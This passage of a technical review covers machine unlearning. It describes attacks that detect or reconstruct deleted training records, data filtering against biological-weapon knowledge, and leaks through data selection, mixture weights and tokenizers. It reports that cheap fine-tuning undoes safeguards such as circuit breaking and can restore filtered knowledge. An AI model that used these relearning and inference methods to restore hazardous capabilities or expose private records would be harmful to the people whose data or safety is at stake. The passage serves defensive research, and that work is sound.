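Bhattacharjee and colleagues' attack, which ranked deleted records above others 95% of the time, relied on this comparison. Across four combinations of features and dataset, that rate (the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) was between 0.89 and 0.98 for batches of 250 deletions. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other images, the attack found 11–36% of the deleted ones. When the attacker saw only predicted labels, the AUC was close to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on CIFAR-100, but the researchers didn't try stronger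 label-only attacks. They suggest adding noise to hide deletions but didn't test it.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can also reconstruct the deleted record. In linear regression, the change in the weights multiplied by the training data's covariance matrix is a multiple of the record's features. The attacker can estimate that matrix from public data of the same kind. Most such models include a constant feature equal to 1 for every record, which gives the right scale. A similar method for classifiers recovered recognizable digits, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs after full retraining. Bertran and colleagues tuned the penalty strength on the private data and kept it after the deletion. Choosing it again might blur the reconstruction if a different value won, but it wouldn't hide that something had changed.

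Language models have the same weakness. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on a collection of texts, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the pretrained models on the same collection with a tenth of it removed. Their attacker has the first half of a deleted passage and both versions of the model. For each possible next word, the attacker measures how much more likely the word is under the old model than under the new one, and exaggerates that difference. With the model Phi-1.5 on one benchmark, the attacker reproduced the second half exactly for 22.4% of the deleted passages, compared with 10.1% using only the old model and 0.4% using only the new one. Publishing the cleaned model therefore helped an attacker who had kept the old one. This risk comes with any accurate deletion, and repeating the tuning doesn't reduce it.

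### What output tests can't show

When a network has been trained in the ordinary way, developers often check unlearning by scoring its outputs, for example by accuracy on the deleted data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based on outputs alone can establish that the data are gone. Someone could retrain a network without the deleted data, then add to its last hidden layer all the features that the original network computed there, connected to the output with weights of zero. The outputs would be identical to the retrained network's for every possible input, so every such score would be identical too. But anyone with access to the weights could still read off whatever the original features contained.

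Nobody would build such a network by accident, but a simpler case can easily arise. A developer who wants a network to forget a class can delete that class's output unit. The network then never gives that answer, but its hidden layers don't change. The researchers tried 14 methods of making a small network forget the handwritten digit 3, and 12 of them, including deleting the output unit, reduced accuracy on 3s to zero. They then fitted a linear map from each network's last hidden layer to the original network's and checked how many 3s they could recognize again. They recognized 97% for the network without the output unit and an average of 59% for networks retrained without any 3s.

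The result matters most when a developer releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, because someone who can only query the padded network learns no more from it than from the retrained one. The proof also requires a network with room for extra features, which a ridge regression on known, fixed features lacks because its outputs on enough different inputs determine all its weights.

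### How much carries over to large networks

Exact subtraction works for ridge regression because the data enter it only through sums. In gradient descent, each step depends on the current weights, which depend on every record the model has already trained on, so a record's contribution can't simply be subtracted. The margin rule also needs a limit on how far the weights could have moved. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), which certifies deletion for ridge regression on frozen features, identifies non-linear training as the main obstacle to such limits for deep models.

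A developer can apply these methods to the last layer of a large model, or to small added parts. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) combines sharding with fine-tuning that trains only a few parameters. As with DINOv2, this does not protect people in the original training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test language models.

Exact deletion also requires planning before training. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that a method with access only to the model and the deleted records can't in general both stay close to retraining and return a useful model. Different datasets can produce the same model, but retraining after the same deletion can give different models, so the developer must have stored something that distinguishes the datasets. This is especially clear for settings such as the learning rate,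 because many datasets lead to the same rate and the rate alone doesn't show how close the second-best option was.

The method works for networks of any size if the deleted record was only in the validation set, because removing it doesn't change any candidate's weights. The developer can subtract that record's result from each candidate's total and see whether the winner changes. Storing one bit per result for 20 candidates and 100,000 validation examples takes 250 kilobytes. If another candidate now wins, the developer releases that one, provided its weights still exist. An adaptive search makes this harder, because the record may have influenced which candidates the developer tried. If the record was in the training set, the developer would have to retrain every candidate to find out which would have won.

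## The case that safety requires removing a capability, not every influence

Identifying a single deleted record matters most when the record concerns a person. But a developer who removes papers on engineering viruses usually wants to prevent anyone from using the model to do what the papers teach. On this view, the developer should test what the model can do and how much further training would restore the skill. The developer can keep a learning rate chosen partly by its scores on those papers, because it doesn't contain instructions for growing a virus.

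### Removing data, suppressing outputs and removing a skill

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both called unlearning. Removal means that certain training data no longer affect the model's weights, as when the model is retrained without them. Suppression means the model no longer produces certain content, even if the weights still hold it. A developer can suppress content by training the model further or by putting a filter between the model and its users. Most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress content, and Bogen and colleagues suspect that this is often what people really want.

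A model may still produce content similar to the data that was removed. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data excludes Disney's own drawings. It still produces a figure resembling Mickey Mouse when prompted with his name, because the licensed pictures include personal photographs of the character. Bogen and colleagues add that formulas for toxic molecules can be worked out from high school chemistry, which a developer could hardly remove.

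*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge, such as a single fact, tends to be localized, while a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together. Those pieces may come from different fields, and each may be harmless by itself. For example, a model that has unlearned a particular security exploit might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts. Barez and colleagues therefore consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer only has to remove identifiable records. They expect controlling capabilities to be much harder.

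Protein models can learn part of a skill even when the most relevant data is left out of training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. They tested how closely each version's ranking of mutation effects matched laboratory measurements. With the full data, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion). Without any proteins labelled as viral, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (margin of error 13% to 60%). The filtered models must have learned this from the proteins of other organisms.

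Suppression is also too weak a standard if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the output filter and train the model further. Sometimes this training doesn't need hazardous text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies unlearned language models that recover parts of the forget set after fine-tuning on harmless data. A safety standard for open models therefore has to include how hard it is to restore the removed capability through further training.

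### Models that never trained on the hazardous text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data could meet such a standard. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without documents related to biological weapons. The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers dropped the ones that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. Guessing would get about 25% on either version.

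The filter used a blocklist of technical terms. The strict version dropped every document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.

| Training data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
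|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the removed topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble how it processes hazardous text internally. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

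The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered questions about it well when given the abstract of a relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the model's original lead over guessing. They left the study of resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

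Filtering may work better on single words than on whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and hid individual medical tokens during training. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than a model trained on unfiltered text with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead made the model only as good as one trained on unfiltered text with about one 30th of the computation.

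Barez and colleagues worry that removing knowledge creates blind spots. For example, a model that knows little about security vulnerabilities may fail to recognize and avoid them. Rathi and Radford's results partly address this concern. After training to refuse health questions, their token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. However, the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text, so a developer might not be able to permit one removed topic and forbid another.

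### What relearning costs

The amount of data needed for relearning depends heavily on how one measures success. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in and measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A one-billion-parameter model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The models, filters and subjects differ, but the different measures of success probably explain much of the gap. A model may quickly relearn the vocabulary and style of medical writing, but it has to learn most individual facts one by one.

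Even the larger figure amounts to little money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run like O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable text. Restoring their own largest protein model's ability to predict viral sequences cost $47–79 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Data is easier to get for viral proteins, because their sequences are in public databases.

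It is also unclear whether recovery takes relatively more or less training as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share of the original number of training tokens in larger protein models. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models. The largest model in any of these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, so none of them shows how much protection filtering would give a frontier model.

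### Choices that could make relearning easier

A pipeline choice can affect safety without containing any hazardous information. Suppose a developer chooses the data mixture that gives the highest biology scores, and it contains many biomedical papers. The developer later removes the hazardous papers and retrains with the same mixture proportions. The new model still trains on more related biology than it otherwise would have, so an attacker may need less hazardous text to teach it what was removed. Similarly, the checkpoint with the highest coding score may also relearn hacking fastest.

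Counting bits doesn't answer this objection, because the danger comes from what the choice makes the model learn from the retained data.

No one appears to have tested the objection directly by comparing how much training models need to relearn the capability when their mixtures or checkpoints were chosen with and without the hazardous data. O'Brien and colleagues came close while studying something else. They wanted their unfiltered model to do well on WMDP-Bio so that filtering would have something to remove. For the last 50 billion tokens, they used more scientific text than Olmo 2, an earlier open model with an otherwise similar recipe. Academic papers made up 23% of their mixture. They also stopped training once the models passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered models followed the same recipe for the same number of tokens.

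These models still did little better than chance when they rated answers separately, and they resisted long fine-tuning. A mixture tuned for the dangerous subject therefore doesn't necessarily defeat filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't train a filtered model on a mixture chosen without regard to WMDP-Bio, so nobody knows whether such a model would have relearned more slowly.

An experiment by Glarou and Jaggi gives the objection some indirect support. They trained small models to predict medical documents badly. When they applied this training to whole documents, the models needed 3.05 times as much medical text to recover as after filtering alone. When they applied it only to the medical words, the models kept more of their biology knowledge and needed only 2.4 to 2.9 times as much. Knowledge of a neighbouring subject may therefore speed up relearning, although Glarou and Jaggi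 suggest that errors in labelling the medical words may explain part of the difference.

Even if the objection is right, reselection may not help. A developer who chose the mixture again using only harmless biology tests might end up with just as many biomedical papers. For safety, the developer would do better to test how quickly the model relearns the removed capability with several mixtures or checkpoints, and avoid those that relearn it quickly, whatever data led to them. But this test requires hazardous text, or a close substitute, so the choice would again depend on the kind of data the developer wants to remove.

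### Filters and methods that need the forget set

Filters that remove documents on hazardous topics already depend on such documents. To build their blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget set, a collection of papers on hazardous topics. They kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in those papers rather than in general biology papers, a cutoff they had tuned on other labelled papers. They also trained their classifier on the forget-set papers and on versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The forget set therefore affected which documents the filtered models were trained on, and so affected the models' weights.

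Removing every influence of the forget set would mean discarding the filter too, and the next web crawl could then bring the same material back into the training data. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar tension in suppression, where an operator may have to keep information to block it. For example, Facebook once asked users to upload intimate images of themselves so it could find and remove copies on its platform.

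Glarou and Jaggi's method uses the forget set even more directly. The developer first filters the training data, then follows every 50 steps of ordinary training with one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. At one billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. Hiding medical tokens raised the requirement only to 230,000. RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal response to hazardous text towards random noise, raised it to 150,000. Glarou and Jaggi's method hardly changed general performance, and it reduced performance in biology only slightly more than filtering alone did.

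The gain grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at one billion, but each result comes from a single pretraining run. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's training data, and by a rough calculation, training on that much text would take less than a minute on one Nvidia H100 chip.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method that needs the hazardous data. The developer trains the model on this data but steers what it learns into designated parameters that can then be deleted. In tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia, the method balanced forgetting and general ability better than filtering did, and the removal held up under adversarial fine-tuning.

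None of these methods produces the model that would have existed without the forget set. With Glarou and Jaggi's method, an outsider might recognize a suppressed document because the model gives it an unusually low probability. Recognizing a published virology paper this way would do little harm, but recognizing a patient's record could reveal what the patient wanted to hide. A developer who removes data for both privacy and safety therefore can't rely on a capability test alone. Bogen and colleagues add that developers may have to remove illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, from the training data regardless of what the model can do.

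Tuning on hazardous data can also make removal look more successful than it is. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on artificial harmful documents, which they made by having a language model answer WMDP questions. They then compared three filters by how much each lowered WMDP scores and reported the best filter's result on the same benchmark. That filter may have scored best partly by luck, or it may work better on WMDP than on other dangerous knowledge. Performance on the artificial documents also predicted a classifier's effect poorly, since adding the classifier that did best on them slightly raised the trained model's WMDP score.

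O'Brien and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, because the WMDP forget set includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions. To reduce the risk of overfitting, O'Brien and colleagues did little tuning of their classifier. A more convincing test would use hazardous questions that played no part in building or choosing the filter.

Synthetic text can replace some of the expert-selected papers. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) uses generated textbook material to unlearn the biosecurity and cybersecurity topics in WMDP. The researchers still had to search a grid of settings for each unlearning method. If a developer scores such a search on hazardous questions, the chosen settings depend on those questions even though the training text is synthetic.

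### What developers do now

OpenAI reused an existing filter to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of the open-weights model it released in 2025, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman of the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls the big AI companies "incredibly secretive" about how they prepare their data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had tested the result.

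The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text of the language model Beam. Beam's developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters against weapons-related content, and for unlearning methods with tests of whether someone can easily train the knowledge back in.

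Sharing a filter is meant to spread the forget set's influence to the models of every developer who uses it. But a classifier that recognizes hazardous documents could also help an attacker find them in a public web crawl, and finding good data may be the attacker's main obstacle. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter removed. Developers may need to be similarly careful with the filter itself, though they could safely publish a learning rate tuned on the same documents.

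## Evidence from data selection, data mixtures and tokenizers

A filter built from hazardous papers affects a language model only by determining which text the model trains on. Private data can affect a model in the same indirect way. Suppose a hospital has a few hundred scans, too few to train on and too sensitive to expose. It can use them to pick similar images from a large public collection and train only on those. If a patient later asks for deletion, the hospital might answer that the model never trained on the patient's scan, so the weights contain nothing to delete.

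Wahdany and colleagues tested that answer in *Curation Leaks*. In their set-up, private records guide the selection of other data, the model trains on that other data, and an attacker tries to detect the private records.

### Two ways to score a public image

The public pool held 12.8 million captioned images from the web. As stand-ins for private data, the researchers used six standard collections, including satellite photographs, pictures of food and microscope images of tissue. They studied two common ways of choosing images from the pool.

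The simpler one looks for public images that closely resemble a private image. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns each image x into a list of 768 numbers, φ(x). The score of a public image is its similarity to the nearest image in the private set T:

s(x) = max over t in T of cos(φ(x), φ(t)).

The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and less than 1 otherwise. The developer keeps the public images with the highest scores.

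The other method, TRAK, estimates how much training on a public image would help a model with the private ones. It uses gradients, which give the direction in which the weights should move to do better on an example. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also helps with the other. With n private images, the score is

s(x) = (1/n) · Σ Φ(x)ᵀG_t,

where the sum runs over the private images. G_t is the gradient for private image t, compressed to 32,768 numbers, and Φ(x) is the public image's gradient, adjusted for directions that many public images share.

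A nearest-neighbour score depends on a single private image, whereas a TRAK score is an average that weights all of them equally. Each image therefore contributes 1% of the average when there are 100 private images and 0.002% when there are 50,000.

### What the scores and the selection give away

The attacker in these experiments has the public pool and a list of candidate images, and knows the scoring method. They try to find out which candidates were in the private set. Some developers publish their selected datasets, and a few also publish the scores.

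A nearest-neighbour score measures a public image's similarity to the closest private image, so an attacker can easily use it to infer which candidates were in the private set. Suppose a public image has a score of 0.83, and three candidates have similarities to it of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.60. The candidate at 0.83 was almost certainly in the private set, because it accounts for the score. The candidate at 0.91 was not, because its presence would have raised the score to at least 0.91. The candidate at 0.60 may or may not have been in the set. The attacker repeats this for every public image and adds up the evidence for and against each candidate. For nearest-neighbour scores, this method matched the best result any attack could achieve. With 1,000 private images from CIFAR-10, an attack on the scores found 98.4% of the private images at a false positive rate of 1%.

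Some private images are safe because they are never the nearest neighbour of anything in the pool. This was true of 98% of the tissue images but only 34% of the images in STL-10, a collection of everyday photographs. The pool came from the web, which presumably has many pictures of animals and vehicles and few of tissue samples.

TRAK's averaging protects data differently. In the paper's main comparison, attacks on TRAK scores did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. But with only 1,000 private images, an attack found all of them at a 1% false positive rate. An attack in the appendix reached an AUC of 0.94 on a private set of about 24,000 images, so a set of that size doesn't guarantee safety. This attack treats each score as an equation and solves for the members by least squares. Since TRAK compresses gradients to 32,768 numbers, the scores provide at most 32,768 independent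 equations, however large the pool is. In principle, this limit protects a private set only when the attacker has more than 32,768 candidates.

Often an attacker sees only which public images the developer selected. For nearest-neighbour selection, the attacker can start by guessing that every candidate was in the private set, run the selection, and compare the result with the real one. If the attacker's run selects a public image that the real selection left out, the candidate nearest to that image loses a vote. If it misses an image that the developer selected, the candidate nearest to that image gains a vote. The attacker drops candidates with negative totals and repeats the process with the rest. After about ten rounds, this recovered the private set except for the images that had no influence on any score.

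### Planting images to attack the final model

An attacker who can only query the finished model has a harder task, so Wahdany and colleagues had to assume that this attacker can also add a few images to the public pool before the selection. Each added image closely resembles a particular private image and as few others as possible, so the developer is likely to select it only if that private image is in the set. The attacker also gives it an unrelated caption, such as "ratatouille" for a picture of an aeroplane. If the finished model connects aeroplanes with ratatouille, the developer must have selected the added image, so the private image was probably in the set.

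TRAK tends to reject images with wrong captions, so the attacker targeting TRAK keeps the correct caption and adds to it, as in "an image of an airplane and ratatouille". Five planted images left a detectable signal even among a million training images.

The attack on nearest-neighbour selection worked best on satellite photographs. With 100 private images, it found 21.4% of them at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would find 1%. The attack worked even better against TRAK when the private set was small, but it weakened quickly as the set grew. A developer would most want to train on public data instead when the private set is small.

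These figures describe a possible attack more than a common one. The researchers report no successful attack on a finished model that didn't use planted images. In most runs, they didn't train a model and only checked whether the developer's method selected the planted images. They trained models in the other runs to confirm that planted images leave a signal. The 21.4% therefore assumes that the attacker can always detect a selected image from the model's answers, which may be optimistic for a model trained differently.

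### Adding noise to the selection

The researchers then made both methods differentially private. For nearest-neighbour scoring, they added noise to each similarity before taking the maximum. They also tried replacing the nearest neighbour with the average of all private images and adding noise to that average. For TRAK, they limited the length of each private gradient and added noise to the average gradient. The table gives the share of 1,000 private CIFAR-10 images that an attack on the scores found at a 1% false positive rate.

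| ε | Nearest neighbour | Average image | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 1.6% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

At ε = 10, all three are close to the 1% expected from guessing. They also drop sharply at ε = 100, but the formal guarantee there is meaningless because it allows an output to be e¹⁰⁰ times as likely with a record as without it. Protection at ε = 100 therefore depends on the attack. This attacker had prepared with noiseless scores, and one who expected the noise might do better.

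The nearest-neighbour guarantee also seems weaker than the stated ε suggests. The noise formula has no term for the number of public images, so ε appears to cover the score of only one. But each private image is used to score all 12.8 million public images, and the privacy losses add up. The average-image method and TRAK avoid this problem because the developer adds noise once, to the average, and computes every score from that noisy average.

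Noise also makes the selection worse. At ε = 10 and the paper's δ of 10⁻⁵, the noise on each similarity has a standard deviation of about 0.97, while similarities range only from −1 to 1. With that much noise, nearest-neighbour selection can hardly separate good matches from bad ones. Wahdany and colleagues leave a thorough study of this trade-off to later work. Averaging without noise looks like the better option in the table, although an average image may represent a varied private set poorly.

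### Deleting a record that guided the selection

Nearest-neighbour selection has an unusual advantage for unlearning, because deleting a private image that was never the nearest neighbour of a public one changes no score. The selection and the model are already what they would have been without that image. In the experiment with tissue images, this is true of about 98% of deletion requests, and the developer can prove it by storing the nearest private image for each public one. For the rest, the developer has to rescore only the public images whose nearest neighbour was deleted, and retrain the model only if the selection changes. With TRAK, every deletion changes every score slightly, so the developer has to check the whole ranking.

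Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else. The researchers removed the 5% of private images that were most vulnerable to attack and reran the nearest-neighbour selection. Those images had determined the scores of 31% of the public pool. Other private images then became the nearest neighbours, and more than 80% of the remaining images became easier to identify. Removing a random 5% had little effect. If the people most at risk are the ones who ask for deletion, honouring their requests correctly could increase the risk for the people whose data remains.

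### How developers tune a data mixture

Mixture weights are a much coarser choice than the selection of individual documents, since they set only the share of training text from each source or topic. Researchers usually estimate good weights with small models. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) train a 280-million-parameter model and keep raising the weight of the domains where it lags furthest behind a reference model. They then use the resulting weights to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The weights depend only on the training text, because the method uses no test questions.

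*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the approach the Olmo team later took, and fits its regression to the results of 512 tiny models. The regression predicts the results for a million mixtures in less than ten seconds. *RegMix* then averages the 100 mixtures with the best predicted results, which makes the choice less sensitive to errors in the regression.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the Olmo team's version in detail and compare the options at each step. For each test i, they model the error as

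f_i(p) = c_i + exp(A_i · p),

where p is the list of mixture weights, c_i is the error that no mixture can remove, and A_i holds one number per domain. A negative number means that more text from that domain lowers the error on that test. The developer fits these numbers to the results of the small models, then finds the weights that minimize the average error. Two other terms affect the answer. A small penalty keeps the weights near the natural sizes of the domains, and a cap limits how often the model can train on the same text.

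### Removing one domain

If a developer has to delete a whole domain, the quick solution is to keep the ratios among the remaining domains. Chen and colleagues give the example of three domains with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Removing the first and keeping the one-to-two ratio between the others gives them weights of 0.33 and 0.67. Whether these are still the best weights depends on the deleted domain's role in the mixture.

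In an invented example, the first two domains are equally useful collections of computer code and the third is ordinary web text. The error is exp(−4(p₁ + p₂)) on coding questions and exp(−4p₃) on general questions, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the domains' shares of the mixture. The average of the two errors is lowest when code and web text each make up half of the mixture. The developer splits the code evenly between the two collections, so the shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The owner of the first collection then withdraws it.

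| | Code | Web text | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| After deletion, keeping the ratio | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.167 |
| After deletion, choosing again | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.135 |

The remaining code should take over the deleted code's whole share, but the old ratio gives it only a third of the mixture. The average error is 23% higher than it would be with the best mixture. An observer who can work out the best mixture for the remaining data would notice that the model was trained on too little code, and could guess that the developer once had another source of it.

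If the three domains had instead covered unrelated subjects, each helping equally with its own test, the best weights would have been a third each before the deletion and a half each afterwards. Keeping the old ratio between the two remaining domains also gives a half each, so the mixture would contain no trace of the deleted one. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from reusing old ratios is at most the product of a constant, the distance between the old and new best ratios, and a "coupling" term that is large when the reused and recomputed domains affect the same tests.

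They also compared reuse with a full new search over a realistic sequence of five changes to the data, which included removing a collection of algebra code and ended with 64 domains. Their best reuse method recomputed some weights and kept others, and it achieved 98% of the full search's improvement. Matching the full search's mixture would mean moving 6.7% of the training text from one domain to another. Some of that difference must be noise, since two full searches with different random seeds wouldn't agree exactly either. The figure is still a rough measure of how much an inherited mixture can differ from a fresh one while performing almost as well.

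A fresh search also adds little computation for a developer who is already retraining a large model. The recommended number of small models is three times the number of domains plus three, which is 195 for 64 domains. By a standard estimate, training all of them takes about one ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. But the developer has to train new small models instead of reusing the old results, because the old ones were trained on the deleted domain too.

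### What mixture weights reveal about individuals

Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues judge mixture weights by the quality of the resulting models, and neither group tries to infer a training record from the weights. The 6.7% figure measures how far an inherited mixture departs from a fresh one after whole domains have changed. It doesn't measure the effect of deleting a single document, which would usually alter the small models' scores by far less than a change of random seed.

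The cap on repetition is an exception, at least in theory. Suppose a domain has 10 billion tokens, the model will train on a trillion, and the developer allows at most four repetitions. The domain's weight can't exceed 4 × 10 billion ÷ 1 trillion, or 4%. If the domain is useful enough to reach that limit, its exact token count can be calculated from its weight. Deleting a 1,000-token document lowers the limit by four billionths, so an observer who knew the rest of the domain could tell from a weight published to nine decimal places whether the document was included. Rounding the weight to a tenth of a percent would almost always hide the difference. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their mixtures, but they often publish a tokenizer, which outsiders can use to estimate a mixture.

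### How a tokenizer records its training text

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with text split into single bytes, which for English are mostly letters, and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs. The most frequent pair becomes a new token. If "t" and "h" occur together most often, every such pair becomes "th", and the count starts again. A later step may join "th" and "e" into "the". The process stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. The result is an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies in that order to any new text.

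Each merge therefore records that one pair was more common than all others at that point in the process. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this to work out what kinds of text the developer used. Suppose a tokenizer was built from English and computer code, and α is the share of code. The attacker counts three pairs in samples of each (again with invented numbers):

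| Pair | Per 1,000 bytes of English | Per 1,000 bytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| two spaces | 1 | 40 |
| t, h | 20 | 4 |
| r, e | 14 | 10 |

If the first merge in the list joins two spaces, that pair was more common than "th", so 40α + 1(1 − α) ≥ 4α + 20(1 − α), which means α is at least about 0.35. If the second merge is "th", that pair was more common than "re", so 4α + 20(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 14(1 − α), which means α is at most 0.5. These two merges narrow the share of code to between about 35% and 50%, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges.

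The attacker's samples never exactly match the developer's text, so some of these inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues let each inequality fail by some amount and use linear programming to find the mixture with the smallest total failure. On tokenizers they trained on five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. It was about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary.

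Estimates put the training data of GPT-2's tokenizer at 99% English text, GPT-3.5's at 63% code, and GPT-4o's at 39% non-English text. A tokenizer's training data can differ from its model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the original LLaMA's training data, but the estimate for its tokenizer is 23%. A company that deletes a book from its model's training data may therefore miss a copy in the tokenizer's training data.

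### Testing whether a website was in the data

A mixture estimate describes millions of documents at once. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a tokenizer reveals that its developer used a particular website. They took 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites, and tried to tell whether each site had been used in training.

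The order of the merges did not reveal whether a website was in the tokenizer's training data (AUC of 0.49 to 0.50, where 0.50 is chance), because one website has little effect on how often a common pair like "th" occurs. The paper's best attack uses unusual tokens instead. The attacker trains 96 shadow tokenizers, some with the site and some without it, and notes which tokens appear only when the site is included. If the real tokenizer contains many of these tokens, the site was probably in its data. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this attack had an AUC of 0.77 and identified 35% of the included sites at a 1% false positive rate.

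Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why unusual tokens matter with a simplified model in which a string becomes a token if it occurs more often than some cutoff, say 500 times. A string that occurs 5,000 times on other sites becomes a token whether or not the site in question is included, so finding it in the vocabulary doesn't show whether the site was included. A string that occurs 200 times elsewhere and 400 times on this site becomes a token only if the site is included. The best evidence therefore comes from strings that are rare in general but frequent on one site.

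The newer attack measures how much of a site's text the tokenizer encodes with rare tokens, and compares this with shadow tokenizers trained without the site. It raised the AUC to 0.875 with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and needed at most 20 shadow tokenizers. At a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate rose only from 34.6% to 36.8%, and with a vocabulary of 80,000 the older attack found more sites. Both attacks work better on larger vocabularies, which have a lower cutoff and so include more rare strings. Developers have been moving towards larger vocabularies because these encode text in fewer tokens.

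These tests concern whole websites, and Tong and colleagues found that sites with more pages are easier to detect. One person's single page on a large site would hardly ever make a string frequent enough to become a token, though thousands of appearances of a username might.

### Removing tokens after training

A developer could respond to a deletion request by removing the tokens that came mainly from the deleted text. Jain and colleagues found that this reduced the AUC of their original attack to 0.55, close to chance. An attacker who knew about the removal reached an AUC of 0.69 by looking for text that the edited tokenizer splits into unusually many pieces. Removing tokens leaves gaps in the vocabulary that a tokenizer trained without the deleted text would have filled with the next most common strings.

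Removing every token below a minimum count has similar limits. With a minimum of 64, the AUC was still about 0.77. Raising the minimum to 256 lowered it to 0.59 but removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens, which would make the tokenizer far less efficient. Randomizing the merge order left the AUC at 0.71, as expected if the order carries little evidence about any single site. The researchers didn't test a tokenizer trained with differentially private counts, which would address the problem at its source.

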